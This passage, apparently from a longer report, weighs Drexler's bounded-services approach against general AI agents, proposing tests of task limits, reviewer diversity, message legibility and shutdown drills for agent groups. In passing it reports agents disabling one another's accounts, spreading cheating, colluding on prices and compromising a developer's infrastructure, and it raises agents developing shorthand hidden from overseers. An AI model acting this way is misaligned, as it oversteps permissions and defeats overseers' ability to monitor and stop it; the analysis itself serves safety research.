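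People who work with AI agents may also stop contributing much. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play together. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to decisions where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

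Branwen's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that adapts to early results can often reach an answer with far fewer patients than a fixed trial, and an AI system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from the same effort. Scott Alexander raised a related doubt about Drexler's model in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), asking how far developers can separate thinking from agency. People decide which books to read and whose advice to seek, and programs that make such choices might eventually outperform programs that don't. His doubt was reasonable, since research agents now choose each search based on the last one.

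These arguments are stronger against proposals for systems that never act than against Drexler's, which includes services that act, such as self-driving cars. But they suggest that people will give agents longer tasks and fewer checks. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The Claude Code users in section 8 who turned off permission checks fit this account. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop this change in some fields.

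Competition may also favour general agents over limited ones. Rohin Shah (2019), who reviewed Drexler's report, expected services to come first because they need less computing power. But once developers could train one general agent for a whole job, he expected it to do better than a collection of services at most tasks. Alexander gave the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, which has few past cases to learn from and requires common sense from many fields. Drexler answers that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a bounded job.

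Shah's expectation has held up well for models, as section 5 described, and this changes what "limited" means. Drexler's efficient translator couldn't plan a car journey because it never learned how. The agent that reads the bicycle maker's accounts in section 2 probably runs on a model that could also write software or negotiate a contract. Only its instructions and permissions limit it, and a mistake by its developer can remove those limits instantly.

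### An aim that no agent has

A group can work towards something that none of its agents is trying to achieve. Suppose the bicycle maker uses three agents for advertising. The first writes ten advertisements a week, the second shows each one to 1,000 people, and the third picks the one that sells the most bicycles as the model for the next week's advertisements. Each job ends within the week. After a year, the group has tried about 500 advertisements, and it may have settled on ones that frighten parents about their children's old bicycles, because those sold the most and were repeatedly selected.

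The advertising agents also illustrate a worry that Alexander attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano in the Slate Star Codex review. AI services may be better at pursuing measurable targets, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving people something of real value. Keeping tasks short doesn't solve this problem if every task uses the wrong measure.

Drexler calls tendencies of this kind tropisms, a word for the way plants turn towards light. He points out that the world economy already accumulates resources and improves its technology without a will of its own. A group without a will has no reason to deceive the person who corrects it, but it can do a lot of harm before anyone corrects it. Drexler also warns that linked services could develop risky behaviour resembling an agent's, and says that the conditions for avoiding this need more study.

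Such a change may also go unnoticed. If three companies supply the advertising agents, each can test its own agent and find nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a group of agents in an open network could outcompete the others and use its resources to resist correction.

Both sides could probably accept a group if its tasks end, its agents really differ from one another, and people can read its messages and stop it. They disagree about whether useful groups will keep these properties.

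### Do the tasks stay bounded?

An agent whose task has a definite end can still have reason to seek power before finishing it. Shah notes this exception when summarising Drexler's argument, and the Claude agents in section 7 are an example. Each only had to rewrite a program, but they disabled one another's accounts because they were in each other's way. An agent therefore needs limits on its time, resources and methods as well as a finite goal.

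A short task can also have long consequences. In the comments on Shah's review, Wei Dai imagined a planning service that works briefly on a cure for cancer, returns a plan and stops. The plan might involve deceiving anyone who could interfere. Shah agreed that the dangerous goals could move "one level up", from the service into the plan, but he thought they would be easier to deal with there because people can read and reject a plan. That safeguard disappears if somebody in a hurry connects the planner directly to a program that carries out its plans, much as today's agents already work.

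Learning after release is another difficulty. Drexler's services are mostly stable products that developers test before use, but Shah points out that some systems learn or plan while they run. An agent that keeps long-term notes may behave differently in its tenth week than it did in testing. Alexander also worried that training in simulated worlds might produce agent-like drives that developers wouldn't recognise.

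Drexler concedes much of this in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He describes the services model as an addition to concerns about agents, not a replacement for them, and expects that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". His case for safety therefore can't depend on nobody building them. In the 2019 report, he hoped that people would have very capable services first and use them to prepare defences.

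Dai doubted there would be time, because somebody could connect the services into a general agent as soon as they existed. He also suspected that the services most useful for safety would be among the last to be developed. Companies have recently released general agents alongside specialised products, which gives some support to his first doubt.

A developer could test whether bounded tasks keep agents' aims bounded by giving agents a fixed deadline and budget, and leaving extra money, passwords or computing power within reach. It would count against Drexler if the agents kept taking things they didn't need, and in his favour if they left them alone even as tasks grew from an hour to a month. The developer would also have to test agents in groups, because each of the advertising agents would pass if tested alone.

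Many deployed agents have spending limits and stop when they finish, but their tasks are getting longer, and the agents in the enzyme search kept creating new tasks for themselves. A single developer can set a deadline for a whole group like that one. On an open network, an agent whose time runs out may already have passed the work to another owner's agent, which has a different deadline or none.

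### Are the agents really different?

The largest groups so far have mostly been copies of one model, so Drexler's argument about critics doesn't apply well to them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies also share the model's faults, so they are less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

Shared faults remove much of the extra safety that many reviewers would otherwise give a group of copies. They don't make the group worse than a single general system, which has the same weakness when millions of people use it. But the group may be worse in one respect, because an agent can pass a bad habit to others, as happened with the cheating described in section 6.

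A developer can measure the diversity of a group of reviewers by planting errors and deceptive proposals and counting how many get past all of them. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10%. If their misses are independent, about 0.1% will get past all three. If 8% get past all three, the second and third reviewers add very little. The test has to include deliberate deception because reviewers that make different arithmetic mistakes might still accept the same plausible lie.

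Some evidence favours Drexler, since differences between agents generally weakened the price collusion in section 7. A developer could therefore use another company's model as the reviewer, but it would have to share its data with a competitor and pay that competitor. An open network brings together agents from many makers without such an arrangement, but hundreds of brands may run on the same few models, so a customer can't tell from two agents' names how independent they are.

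### Can people follow the messages?

Shah considers it an advantage of Drexler's model that an overseer can see what information a service received and which other services it used, even if nobody understands how the service works internally. A developer can also deliberately leave an ability out of an agent. If an agent that reads documents has to ask another agent to send an email, the request appears in a log. But this works only if the first agent has no other way to send email, which is harder to guarantee when it runs on a general model with internet access.

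Agents today mostly communicate in ordinary language, so people can read individual messages, but the messages may leave out most of what matters. The Navier–Stokes agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. If the messages averaged 200 tokens, someone who read all of them would have seen about 0.4% of the agents' output.

The contrast with a single system is also less sharp because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Tomašev and colleagues think reading this reasoning could help catch bad behaviour early, but they add that researchers still don't know how faithfully such methods reveal what a model is doing. The same doubt applies to an agent's message about why it needs a file. The clear advantage of a group is that an operator can compare this message with the permissions the agent requested and the files it opened.

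If developers train a group of agents only on its results, the agents might develop a shorthand that people struggle to understand. Developers could test for this by having a separate program rewrite every message in plain words before delivering it. If the group then did much worse, either the rewriting had lost ordinary details or the original messages contained something that human readers were missing. Developers could also ask people to predict the agents' next actions from the messages alone.

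The developer of a group can run both tests because it controls the channel. On an open network, the hotel's agent from section 1 may send a clear message to the traveller's agent while keeping its own instructions and memory private. A2A allows this by design, and the hotel has good commercial reasons to keep them private. The traveller can read the offer but can't tell whether the hotel's agent coordinated it with twenty other hotels.

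### Can anyone stop the whole group?

A company can turn off a single general system running on its own computers if it notices the danger and the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere. It can stop a group of agents on those computers in much the same way. OpenAI stopped a group in July 2026, but only after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so being able to stop a group doesn't ensure that anyone will do so in time. Tomašev and colleagues would let some automated safety systems, as well as people, stop agents, because people may react too slowly. A false alarm could then interrupt useful work, so they also want a safe way to restart that work.

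An open network is much harder to stop. Suppose 10,000 agents belong to 2,000 owners with five agents each, and 95% of the owners shut theirs down within an hour of a warning. The remaining 500 agents would still be running and could pass unfinished work to agents that never received the warning. Cutting off a shared payment service or directory would affect more agents at once, but it would also interrupt every honest business that relies on the service, so its operator would hesitate unless the danger was obvious.

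A drill would give better evidence of whether a group of agents can be stopped than a product description that mentions an off switch. The organisers could start a harmless task on a test network, let agents delegate it freely for a day, and then order the agents to stop without warning their owners. They would count how many agents were still working after a minute, an hour and a day, and check whether any had passed the task to agents outside the test. A developer can run this drill on its own group before release. For an open network, the owners would first have to agree on who may give the order.
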